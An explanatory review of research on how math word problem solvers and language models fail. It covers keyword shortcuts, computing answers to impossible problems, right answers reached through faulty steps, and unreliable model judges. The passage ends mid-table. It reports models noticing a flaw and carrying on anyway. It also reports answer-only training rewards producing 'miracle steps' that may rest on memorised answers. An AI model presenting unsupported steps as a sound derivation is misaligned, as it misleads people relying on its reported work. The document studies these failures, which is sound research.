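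To see what a solver might be using instead, Patel and colleagues built a simple one that received a problem's words without their order. It got 77.9% right on MAWPS. They examined its attention weights, which indicate how strongly each word contributes to a prediction, and found that it usually relied on a single word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. The solver put all its weight on "every" and correctly wrote 3 × 8. When they changed the problem so that John delivers 24 letters in all and the question asks for the number of houses, the solver again attended to "every" and incorrectly wrote 3 × 24. Patel and colleagues claim only that a solver can get high scores on these collections this way, not that all solvers do.

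Repetitive collections make such shortcuts more effective. Miao and colleagues found that 85% of the problems in MathQA had the same wording as another problem once they ignored names, numbers and common function words. A network trained on these problems can do well by recalling the expression that goes with a familiar text. Patel and colleagues removed some of this advantage in SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems they made by varying 100. Some variations keep the story but change the question. The best solver got 43.8% of the problems right, and 30.8% when the question was removed.

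Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, removed other parts of the text. In their run, one of the networks from the deleted-question test solved 85.7% of the complete MAWPS problems. It solved 80.6% when they deleted all the verbs and 69.9% when they deleted all the nouns. With both deleted, it still solved 55.3%, although a person could hardly tell from what was left what had happened to whom. When only the numbers remained, accuracy fell to 12.2%, so the words did matter, even if their meaning in context mattered less.

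In a second experiment, Newcomb and Kalita deleted words one at a time, always choosing the word whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until the network wrote a wrong expression. For half of the problems the network could solve, this happened only after more than 68% of the words were gone. In one problem, Emily collects cards and receives more from her father, Bruce has some apples, and the question is how many cards Emily has. When only the three numbers and the words "Bruce" and "apples" remained, the network still added the first two numbers and left out the third. It made a mistake only after "Bruce" was deleted. Newcomb and Kalita caution that the network was highly confident about almost everything, including its errors, which makes the order of deletion less trustworthy. This does not change the fact that the network wrote the same correct sum for the full story and for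 the fragment.

More recent work trains language models to recognise incomplete problems. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes removing a sentence with a necessary number from a problem and teaching the model to reply "insufficient information". Half of the training problems are complete, because a model trained only on incomplete ones would learn to give that reply too often. The older solvers had to produce an expression for any input, and a well-formed expression gave no sign that the question was missing.

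Another approach is to show the choice of operation before the calculation. In *Interpretable Math Word Problem Solution Generation Via Step-by-step Planning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a classifier choose the next operation, such as adding two numbers, and a language model write the step to match. By changing the operation by hand, they could lead the model to a different correct solution, which confirms that the displayed choice influenced what the model wrote next. But the classifier is also a neural network, and it outputs the operation without the reasons for choosing it.

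These results also complicate the orchard example. The original sentence contains "another", which often signals addition, and the rewritten one contains "fewer", which often signals subtraction. A network that understood the new sentence better would switch from plus to minus, but so would one that merely associated "fewer" with minus. A sentence stating that there are 255 apple trees, 35 fewer than the pear trees, could help distinguish the two, because the correct first step would be 255 + 35 despite the word "fewer". The published case study locates the error in one relation and traces it to one sentence, but it has no test of this kind, so it doesn't show what the network had learned to do with that sentence.

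## Why do answers that make no sense get through?

In the orchard problem, the half row of pear trees was the first sign of a mistake. The solver still returned 14.5, because nothing in its expression required the number of rows to be whole. Schoolchildren give answers like this too, and researchers in mathematics education studied such answers long before anyone tested a language model.

### The captain's age

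A French study from 1980 gave first- and second-graders this problem: "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" Of these children, 78% calculated an age from the two numbers, for instance 26 + 10 = 36. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) recounts this study and offers an explanation. The children may know that the animals have nothing to do with the captain's age, but they have learned that problems in class have numerical answers, so they give the answer they think the teacher expects. The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld called this the "suspension of sensemaking".

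Children also make mistakes on problems that, unlike the captain problem, have an answer. Steve buys 4 planks, each 2.5 metres long, and wants to know how many 1-metre planks he can cut from them. Multiplying gives 4 × 2.5 = 10. But each long plank yields only two short ones and a half-metre offcut, and he can't join two offcuts into a proper plank, so the answer is 8. If Steve had 4 containers with 2.5 litres of water each, he could fill ten 1-litre bottles. The calculation is the same in both cases, so only someone who thinks about the leftovers will know that it is wrong for planks.

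According to most accounts of word problems, a good solver first pictures the situation and then decides which mathematics fits it. The shortcut, which researchers call direct translation, is to go straight from the numbers and keywords to an equation. Paige and Simon described it in a 1966 study of how people solve algebra problems, taking Bobrow's program STUDENT as their starting point. *The Composition Effect in Symbolizing* (Hefferman and Koedinger, 1997) recounts that they compared the process to translating between English and French with a dictionary, where one looks up each word, writes down the result, and then adjusts the endings and word order.

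Paige and Simon's model of human solvers also had a limited store of background knowledge. When it identified an "age" problem, for example, it added facts that the text usually leaves out, such as that everyone ages at the same rate and that ages are positive whole numbers. Paige and Simon observed that weaker solvers sometimes relied on direct translation alone and did not recognise, for instance, that a board cannot have a negative length.

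A problem with that result is easy to construct. Suppose a carpenter cuts a board into two pieces. The first is three quarters as long as the whole board, and the second is 2 metres longer than the first. If the board's length is *L*, the pieces measure 0.75*L* and 0.75*L* + 2. Together they make up the board, so *L* = 1.5*L* + 2, and *L* = −4. Every part of the equation matches a phrase in the text, and the algebra is correct. But anyone who tries to draw the board will see that it is impossible, because a piece longer than three quarters of the board can't fit into the remaining quarter.

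### What the equation leaves out

Both calculations leave out a condition, just as the bus equation left out the whole-number requirement. The board calculation omits *L* > 0, and the plank calculation omits the requirement that each short plank come from a single long one. A reader who checks only the written steps will miss both omissions.

The two examples call for different corrections. The planks problem is sound, but the solver models it wrongly and should round 2.5 down to 2 before multiplying by 4. In the board problem, the equation fairly translates the text, but the text describes an impossible object. Adding the condition *L* > 0 would correctly leave no solution. An implausible answer can therefore come from a fault in either the solver or the problem, and someone who assumes the solver is at fault may waste time "repairing" a correct equation.

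### A test of five language models

Strohmaier and colleagues wanted to know whether language models have the same weakness as the schoolchildren. They put together 287 word problems and sorted them into four types:

- *Standard* problems, 213 in all, need only arithmetic with the given numbers.
- *Contextual* problems, of which there were 27, have a realistic answer only if the solver considers the situation, as with the planks.
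- *Weird* problems, 20 of them, are unrealistic but solvable. One begins with 27 unicorns left in the world and asks how many of the Scottish ones are female.
- *Nonsensical* problems, another 27, lack necessary information or describe something impossible, as with the captain.

Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from GSM8K and 100 from SVAMP. They expected all of these to be standard, but 17 of the SVAMP problems were weird and 9 were nonsensical. Another 48 problems came from mathematics education, including 20 from PISA, an international school test, and 20 new ones that put the same mathematics in a different setting. The last 39 were classic trick problems from research on children.

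Five OpenAI models each received every problem five times and were told only that they were solving a mathematical word problem. Strohmaier classified all 7,175 answers by hand, and a second person independently classified 8% of them, with good agreement. An answer was "wrong" if it contained an ordinary mistake and "solved" if it gave the obvious calculation. It was "noticed" if it included a remark on the oddity but still gave the calculation, "addressed" if it contained a solution adapted to the situation, and "declined" if it included a statement that no meaningful answer exists.

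The table gives the share of acceptable answers. The obvious calculation is right for a standard problem and acceptable for a weird one. To be acceptable, an answer to a contextual problem must address the situation, and an answer to a nonsensical one must address the flaw or decline to solve the problem.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | Mathematics education | Classic trick problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
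| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 78.6% | 79.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 93.2% | 84.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 92.6% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| o3 | 98.6% | 91.6% | 100.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 92.4% | 97.9% | 80.0% |

The models scored between 86% and 100% on the standard problems, and o3 solved all 213 in every attempt. It got all the selected PISA problems right, while fifteen-year-olds had averaged 41% on them. Every model did worse on the classic trick problems. That set has 20 contextual problems, 18 nonsensical ones and one standard one, so the scores in the last column combine two different skills.

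The models improved most on contextual problems. GPT-3.5-turbo addressed the situation in 47% of its answers and o3 in 85%. Asked about sales of Christmas cards in the months after December, o3 replied that people stop buying them and estimated a total of about zero. In another contextual problem, a man has to tie together 1.5-metre pieces of rope to stretch between two poles 12 metres apart. Dividing gives 8 pieces, but he needs more because the knots use up some of the rope. Only one of the 25 answers took this into account, and it came from GPT-5.

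Progress on nonsensical problems was slower. All five models declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly on questions like the captain's age, where the numbers are obviously irrelevant. When the flaw was less obvious, they often calculated an answer anyway. In 29% of its answers, o3 "solved" the problem with no sign that anything was amiss, and in another 16% it noted the flaw and continued. GPT-4.1 did the same in a problem about peaches, writing that Jill has −3 of them, "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math".

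Written steps, like those in that reply, can mention a fact that contradicts the result, while an equation such as *j* = −3 has no room for a comment. A person who reads the steps will find the remark, but a program that collects only the final number will miss it.

### Do the models fail to make sense of the problem?

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models do not make sense of word problems. They argue that a model which predicts text token by token translates the problem directly into a solution, without forming a picture of the situation, and considers the context only when it can't otherwise reach an answer. But their experiment recorded what the models wrote, which is weak evidence of how they arrived at it. o3 also generates text token by token, and it gave realistic answers in 85% of contextual attempts. Token-by-token generation therefore can't be the whole reason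 the same model accepts a flawed problem.

Their other explanation, which fits the results better, concerns the problems researchers use to train and test models. They reviewed 213 studies of language models and word problems, 146 of which used GSM8K. The most popular collections consist mostly of standard problems, and programs usually score the answers by comparing numbers, so a model gains little by declining to answer. On SVAMP, for example, o3 solved every standard problem, so all 42 of its unacceptable answers came from the 26 weird or nonsensical problems. Ordinary scoring would have given full marks on those too for a number that matched the answer key.

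The instruction may also have contributed. Strohmaier and colleagues told each model that it was solving a mathematical word problem, deliberately putting it in much the same position as a pupil in class. The researchers expect that models would do better if developers trained or prompted them to consider reality.

Some oddities can also arguably be left alone. A pupil who works out that 6 of the 27 unicorns are Scottish and female has practised fractions without being misled about anything real. Another problem gives a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, which is nearly 23 years. o3 multiplied this by weekly savings of $275 and correctly got $324,775, so the problem still works as a multiplication exercise.

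Strohmaier and colleagues seem inconsistent about this. Their scoring accepts the plain calculation for weird problems, but their discussion lists weird problems among those where the models fall into a trap. Whether the plain calculation is acceptable probably depends on what the answer is for. Leaving an odd number unmentioned is harmless in an exercise, but not when the numbers are supposed to describe something real. A farmer who planned a budget with the same program would want to know that someone had typed 1,181 instead of, say, 11.

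### What plausibility checks catch

A plausibility check tests an answer against the situation instead of the equations, so it uses facts that the equations left out. The simplest checks are whether the sign is possible, whether the number has to be whole, whether the units match the question, and whether the size is reasonable. Each of the following answers comes from a calculation with no arithmetic mistakes.

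| Problem | Answer | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A cake has 4 pieces; one child eats 3 and another eats 2. How many are left? | 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 | Sign |
| Four grandchildren share 18 balloons. How many does each get? | 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 | Whole number |
| A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain? | 26 + 10 = 36 | Units |
| What is the smallest number of dots visible on 37 dice on a table? | 825 | Magnitude |
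| How many 1-metre planks can Steve saw from 4 planks of 2.5 metres? | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | None |

*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (Boye and Moëll, 2025) tested eight models on 50 new problems, including the dice problem. The problem gives the minimum number of visible dots as 15 for one die, 20 for two and 26 for three. Pushing 37 dice together so that they hide each other's sides leaves 95 dots visible, which is the correct answer. Four of the models instead tried to fit a formula to the three given numbers. The quadratic formula through them is *n*²/2 + 7*n*/2 + 11, which gives 825 for 37 dice. A die has 21 dots, so 37 dice have only 777, and a program could reject 825 without knowing the best arrangement.

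The units check catches the error in the captain problem only if it follows the units through the calculation. Adding sheep and goats gives a number of animals, but the question asks for years. A checker given only the answer "36 years" will find nothing wrong, since 36 is a positive whole number and an ordinary age for a captain. Here a visible calculation is more useful than the answer alone.

Judging answers by their size can make an impossible problem look solvable. In a variant, a shepherd has 360 sheep and 10 dogs, and the question is again the shepherd's age. Adding gives 370, subtracting gives 350 and multiplying gives 3,600, none of which is a possible age. Dividing gives 36, which is plausible. A pupil or program that tries each operation and keeps the plausible result will answer 36, and nothing in that result will show that the problem can't be solved.

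None of the four checks catches the error in the planks problem. The answer of 10 is positive and whole, the units are right, and ten 1-metre planks have the same total length as the original four. Strohmaier and colleagues used a version with 5 long planks, where the calculation gives 12.5. A whole-number check catches that, but the obvious repair is to round down to 12, which passes every check and is still wrong. Each long plank yields only two short ones, so the correct answer is 10. The whole-number check shows that something is wrong but not what, and rounding removes the only warning.

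Other errors go unnoticed in the same way. If a swimmer's record for 50 metres is 54 seconds, multiplying by four gives 3 minutes 36 seconds for 200 metres. That is a reasonable time for the distance, but it is too fast for this swimmer, who can't keep up a record sprint for four lengths.

Checks on the final answer also miss impossible numbers earlier in a solution. GPT-4.1 said it would "continue", which suggests that Jill's −3 peaches were an intermediate result that a later step could have turned into a positive total. The $324,775 from the harvest season is an ordinary sum of money, so a check on the answer alone would not flag it. To catch either case, a checker needs access to the steps so that it can also test the given numbers and intermediate results.

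A checker also can't apply the same rules everywhere, because a temperature can be negative and an average family can have 2.4 children. *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) describes teachers using language models to adapt problems to pupils' interests. One teacher objected to people eating 7.5 boxes of macaroni cheese because nobody eats half a box. Eating half a box is physically possible, so the teacher was judging what people normally do. A pupil found 8 sushi rolls a minute "kinda absurd", which requires some idea of how long a roll takes to make. Another pointed out that the game in a problem has no tax on items, which no test of the number would have caught.

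Some wrong answers look reasonable until someone draws the situation. In another problem by Boye and Moëll, a dog on a retractable leash runs around six lampposts and back to its owner, and the task is to find how much of the leash is still extended. None of the eight models solved it. In o3-mini's solution, the dog circles the four furthest posts once in each direction, so the loops cancel out and about 6.3 metres of leash remain extended, which is a normal length for a leash. The leash is actually wrapped around those posts, and the outermost ones stand 11.4 metres from the owner, so it must be at least 22.8 metres long. The false step is visible in o3-mini's explanation, but a reader needs a sketch of the dog's route to recognise it.

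### Asking for criticism first

If a model has the relevant knowledge and doesn't apply it, a different prompt might help. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, tested this on models that are now old. They had GPT-4 rewrite 150 GSM8K problems so that each became unreasonable in one of five ways:

- missing information
- an impossible scenario, such as kittens born to a hamster
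- a false assumption, such as a fraction of something that comes only in wholes
- a misused unit, such as a length in grams
- contradictory conditions, such as a group of ten people that also has twenty

People then edited the results to make the flaws less conspicuous, for instance by removing phrases such as "−3 people".

Ma and colleagues first showed some models short false statements that contained either a false assumption or a misused unit. GPT-4 recognised 100% of the false assumptions and 96.6% of the misused units, and GPT-3.5 recognised 93.3% and 100%. When asked to solve unreasonable problems step by step, GPT-4 flagged or corrected 74.6% of them and GPT-3.5 only 32.6%. In one example, a model answered "12.5 trees" to an ordinary prompt but objected to the fraction when the prompt mentioned that the problem might be unreasonable. The gap between recognising false statements and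 flagging bad problems is suggestive, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the statements were short and covered only two kinds of error, while editors had deliberately hidden the flaws in the problems.

Telling the model to criticise the problem before calculating raised the share of unreasonable problems caught to 94.6% for GPT-4 and 88.0% for GPT-3.5. Asking only whether the problem was reasonable raised it less, to 84.0% and 40.6%.

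Ma and colleagues' figures suggest that the critical prompt makes models reject more sound problems, although they write that it leaves performance on these problems unaffected. They report an F1 score, which combines the flaws a model catches with the sound problems it wrongly rejects. If they calculated it in the usual way, GPT-3.5 rejected about 3 of the 150 sound problems with the ordinary prompt and about 70 with the critical one, while GPT-4 went from about 7 to 16. So the critical prompt mostly made GPT-3.5 more likely to reject any problem, whereas it made GPT-4 better at telling flawed problems from sound ones, with a smaller rise in wrong rejections.

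Newer models face the same trade-off in engineering. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The second problem in each pair changed one given value or assumption, which made it physically impossible. They tested 14 models without warning them that a problem might be flawed, and every reply had to include the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models together failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to explain the flaw. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones.

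The wording of the status also affects what a rejection means. "Cannot solve" could mean that the problem is impossible or that it is too difficult for the model, and a user would want to know which. *Soohak* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics questions, includes some that its reviewers had turned down because of logical flaws or missing assumptions. A model gets credit for refusing one of these only if it states that the question has no well-defined answer or leaves out something necessary. Common sense about everyday things like peaches and planks is little help with such questions, so a persuasive solution could easily get past a non-specialist.

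A second experiment tested whether models can recognise an impossible design and, separately, what they do when asked for a complete solution. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, set loads on beams and speeds for spinning disks at known percentages above or below the point where the beam collapses or the disk bursts. Three of the 12 models accepted beams loaded 10 to 30% beyond collapse and reported the problem as "solved", although they had calculated the precise limit when asked for it separately. Many of these solutions even stated that the load exceeded the limit. The same failure occurred in the peach problem, but here software might pass the design on.

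When Yang and Wang asked only whether a design was feasible, two of the models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rejected every impossible new design, including ones they had accepted when asked for a full answer. They rejected no feasible designs. The designs were the same under both questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain this result, though it might explain the one from Ma and colleagues. A separate feasibility question may therefore work better than a general instruction to be critical. But each of these designs had one known limit that a model could calculate, whereas in the problem of the rope between the poles, someone would first have to think of the knots.

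## How often does a right answer rest on wrong steps?

An implausible answer at least gives a reader some reason to look back at the steps. A right answer gives none, even when the steps are faulty. In one problem, Jo is reading a 210-page book at a steady pace. She is now at page 90, an hour ago she was at page 60, and the task is to find how many more hours she needs. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) prints a language model's solution, which amounts to this:

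- Pages left: 210 − 90 = 120
- Pages read in the last hour: 60 − 90 = −30
- Hours needed: 120 ÷ 30 = 4

In the second line the model subtracted in the wrong order, and in the third it dropped the minus sign without giving a reason. Either mistake alone would have led to −4 hours, which checking the sign would catch. Together they cancel, so the final answer of 4 hours is correct.

Researchers call a solution a false positive when its final answer is right but at least one of its steps is wrong. False positives support the case for visible steps, since a person who reads the steps can find errors that a check of the answer misses. But they also weaken that case, because if a right answer can follow a wrong step, a wrong step in a failed solution may not be what made its answer wrong.

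*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) observes that most tests still score only the final answer. Developers often base training rewards on the final answer too, so a faulty method that happens to reach the right answer can earn full reward.

### Early estimates

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) contains one of the first estimates, for Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical and scientific text. The researchers read a mid-sized version's solutions to 100 questions from MATH, 20 at each of its five difficulty levels. Among right answers, the share with incorrect or incomplete reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The overall estimate was only 8% because it gives more weight to the levels where Minerva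 got more answers right. The samples were small, and if each rate is based on 20 right answers, as the multiples of 5% suggest, the 30% represents six solutions.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) covered far more solutions in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* by using a language model to check them. They trained this model, ReasonEval, on solutions with human-labelled steps and used it to score the validity of each step. They counted a solution with a right answer as a false positive if any step scored below 0.25. Across ten models, with 100 attempts at each MATH problem, the false positive rate ranged from 16.5% to 40.6%. It fell as accuracy rose, but levelled off at around 20%. For example, two versions of WizardMath got 18.7% and 31.0% of the answers right, yet their false positive rates were 16.5% and 16.7%.

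Xia and colleagues also had people check solutions from two of the models. The human rates were 29.2% and 28.3%, close to ReasonEval's 29.8% and 31.3%. But the researchers had used the human rates to help choose the threshold of 0.25, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What happens when a model tries many times?

A model can attempt a problem repeatedly and submit its best attempt. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this reduces false positives. It tested three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics on problems from MATH, the AIME and an olympiad-level collection.

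Human annotators checked the solutions step by step for missing steps, faulty logic, wrong calculations and misunderstood concepts. In one AIME solution, the largest Llama model wrote headings about deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating a ratio, but did none of these things before giving the correct answer, 245. A Qwen model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as about 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.

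The annotators could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. The cube-root slip didn't affect the answer either, but Wang and colleagues present it as a false positive, so deciding which errors were minor evidently took some judgement.

False positive rates rose with problem difficulty. On the AIME, the general-purpose models had higher rates than the math models, and being larger did not make up for this. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

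Wang and colleagues had the models write up to 256 solutions per problem, and a second model picked the one it rated highest. With more attempts, the share of picked solutions with right answers generally rose, and so did the share with both right answers and sound steps, but the gap between the two remained. Weighted voting and methods that search for a solution step by step did not close it either.

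Pass@N, a popular measure, counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer, so repeated attempts can inflate the score through luck. If a faulty method has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer on each try, the chance of at least one right answer in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. On AIME problems, pass@N was well above the score for the single best-rated solution when a program compared only the answers, but the difference was considerably smaller when people also read the steps.

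Lewkowycz and colleagues had also noticed false positives, or right answers reached through wrong steps, in Minerva, which solved 84.5% of MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. They examined cases where only one attempt was right and a majority vote had failed, and estimated that 30% of these were false positives. After correcting for false positives, they estimated that the true figure was above 68%.

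### Six ways to reach a right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how faulty reasoning ends in a correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read 680 of its solutions and proposed categories of false positive, which four human annotators checked and refined. The examples in the table are simplified.

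| Kind of false positive | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, sees that *n*² + *n* is even and declares it true for every *n* | 21 |
| Error that doesn't matter | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of *x* | 15 |
| Unchecked condition | Divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0; the solution is *x* = 2 | 34 |
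| Unproved assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral; the triangle with the largest area, which the problem asks about, happens to be | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle step | After some confused steps, suddenly writes the correct *x* = 1003 | 21 |

Some of these faults are much more serious than others. Cancelling digits in 15/54 gives 1/4, but the fraction equals 5/18, so the method is unreliable for other problems. Dropping the minus sign in Jo's problem, however, would give the right answer for any page numbers. In the most common category, every line the model writes may be true, because the fault is a missing check. Whether that counts as a wrong step depends on how complete a solution has to be.

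Mang and colleagues also gave larger models 32 problems on which all of the small model's right answers had been false positives. Human annotators found false positives in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. In one problem, the corners D, E, C and F of two rectangles lie on a single line, and every model overlooked that they could lie in different orders. These figures are a poor guide to the models' usual rates, since the researchers chose problems where such faults were likely. They add that o4-mini's solutions were often very brief, which made some hard to judge.

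### Did the model already have the answer?

Miracle steps look the most suspicious. In an example from Mang and colleagues, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and on the next line writes *x* = 73, which is correct but doesn't follow from any of the earlier steps.

The researchers tested whether the small model could produce such answers without reasoning by making it reply with only a final answer and collecting its 64 most likely replies for each problem. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the collection. They included it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds of false positive.

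Chance can't account for this, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 64 different random guesses would include it only 6.4% of the time. The problems were also hard for this model, so it is unlikely to have solved them without writing out the working. Mang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised some of the answers from its training text, though they acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation and that approximation or educated guessing may contribute.

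The comparison does not include sound solutions, so it is unclear whether 83% is unusual for problems the model gets right. Finding an answer among the top 64 also shows only that it was available to the model. Showing that the model used it instead of its written steps takes a different kind of experiment.

### Rewarding the whole solution

If training on answers alone encourages such shortcuts, marking the steps might discourage them. Mang and colleagues had Gemini write a ten-point marking rubric for each training problem. The rubrics had to accept any valid method but require solutions to link their steps explicitly and check the necessary conditions. The researchers then trained a second small model to mark solutions with these rubrics, and its marks replaced the reward for a right answer.

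The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one right and sound solution in 1,024 attempts, as judged by Gemini, rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this increase to longer solutions, which gave the model more opportunities for small slips.

In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of a reflection in the *x*-axis, a move 2 units up and a reflection in the *y*-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the solver must find where it started. The model trained on answers treated each part of a round as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right, because any two rounds return a point to its starting position. The model trained on rubrics found this property and used it to derive the answer. It then wrote (7,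 1) instead of (7, 3) in an optional check. Both solutions count as false positives, but only the second contains a valid derivation.

The human labels show a smaller improvement than Gemini's figures. Annotators judged 38% of the right answers to be false positives after training on answers, and 33% after training on rubrics. The rubric-trained model still produced 304 sound solutions in this sample, compared with 251 from the answer-trained model. The count of miracle steps may also overstate the method's benefit, because it leaves out faulty solutions that Gemini had given full marks, which a rubric can't penalise. The researchers also couldn't separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of using a much stronger model as the teacher.

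### Rates for models of 2026

The most careful count for recent models concerns physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Physicists read about three quarters of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

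But very few of those steps mattered to the answer. In 8 solutions, the model made the error while exploring an idea or repaired it later. Another 7 errors were in supplementary claims, and 7 were slips in numbers or algebra that left the answer unchanged. Only 2 solutions lacked a valid argument. One of them answered a question about whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player adds a mute. The model correctly answered that it goes down, but its argument was about an amplitude instead of the frequency.

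So the rate is 16% if every false step counts and about 1% if only decisive ones do, although the lower figure rests on two cases, too few for a reliable estimate. Someone who finds a false step in a failed solution should likewise check whether later steps depend on it before treating it as the cause.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 66 of 996 right answers in mathematics (6.6%) received very low marks for their reasoning. Under its guidelines, human markers award points for covering a standard list of steps, so some of these solutions may have scored low only because they took an unusual route.

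Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found higher rates, but they counted shortcuts, meaning that a model searches, guesses or recalls a formula where the problem calls for a derivation. On competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, 8.2% of right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro used a shortcut, compared with 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 21.2% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 44.1% from GPT-4.1, a much weaker model from 2025. On easy problems, only 2.2% of all solutions used a shortcut.

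A shortcut needn't contain a wrong step. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because the model didn't use the number theory the problem was meant to test. The solution is still sound, since a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Their shortcut rates are therefore useful for judging what a test measures, but they don't measure how often reasoning is faulty.

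### Can another model assign the labels?

Human experts are slow and expensive, so most large counts use a language model as the judge. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones on 859 right answers. The annotators judged 35% of them to be false positives, ranging from 14% on MATH to 53% on an olympiad collection. Gemini missed only 9 of these 304 false positives, but it also flagged 93 solutions that the annotators considered sound, 24% of all it flagged. Its verdicts alone would have put the overall false-positive rate at 45%. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini "makes very few spurious accusations", citing a precision of 98.1%, but that figure is the share of solutions Gemini passed that the annotators also considered sound, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini's accusations were wrong.

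Ren and colleagues' rates, by contrast, are probably too low. Their panel of models missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions.

Two judges can also disagree widely. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) had two recent models each assess 1,000 solutions from the same training collection. Fable 5.1 rated 92.3% correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated 77.8% correct. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), GPT-5.2's marks for human students' solutions were severely off in 41.1% of cases, while human markers never disagreed that badly with one another.

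Other comparisons are more encouraging. On school examinations, *LiveK12Bench* (2026) reports agreement with human experts of 0.82 for a single GPT-5 judge and 0.87 for a panel, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts reached 0.92 with each other. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a judge given a reference solution agreed with International Mathematical Olympiad medallists on 48 of 50 proofs when deciding whether each was acceptable.

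Giving the judge only the correct final answer is less helpful. Yeadon and colleagues tried this with eight models. The judges caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer, since the answers did not match. They showed no sign of improvement on faulty solutions with a right answer. In another test, seven of the judges read solutions with wrong answers but were told that those answers were correct. They flagged errors 66 points less often than when they had the true answer. In more than half of the cases where a judge had previously identified the exact faulty step, it now accepted the solution. A false positive always matches the answer key, so a judge that relies on the key is likely to miss the errors it is supposed to count.

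## Can people and programs find the faulty step?

Visible steps help diagnose an error only if a person or program can find the faulty one. Researchers have tested both, mostly on solutions in which the researchers already knew where the first error was.

### Four layouts for the same solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 undergraduates at two US universities check solutions to GSM8K problems. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. One was sound, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong operation, a wrong unit conversion, a number that didn't match the text or a missing step. Students who judged a solution wrong also had to name the faulty step.

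One of the problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The sides measure 5 and 10 feet, so the answer is 50. Each student saw all ten solutions in one of four formats:

- Plain text had all the steps in order below the problem.
- Stepped text showed one step at a time, with buttons for going forwards and back.
- Pseudo-code had one line per step and a panel with the current value of each variable.
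- The graph had boxes for the quantities and arrows for the operations that connect them.

The last three formats also kept the problem on the left of the screen, with a short list of its main quantities, and gave each variable its own colour.

| Format | Right verdict | Faulty step located | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
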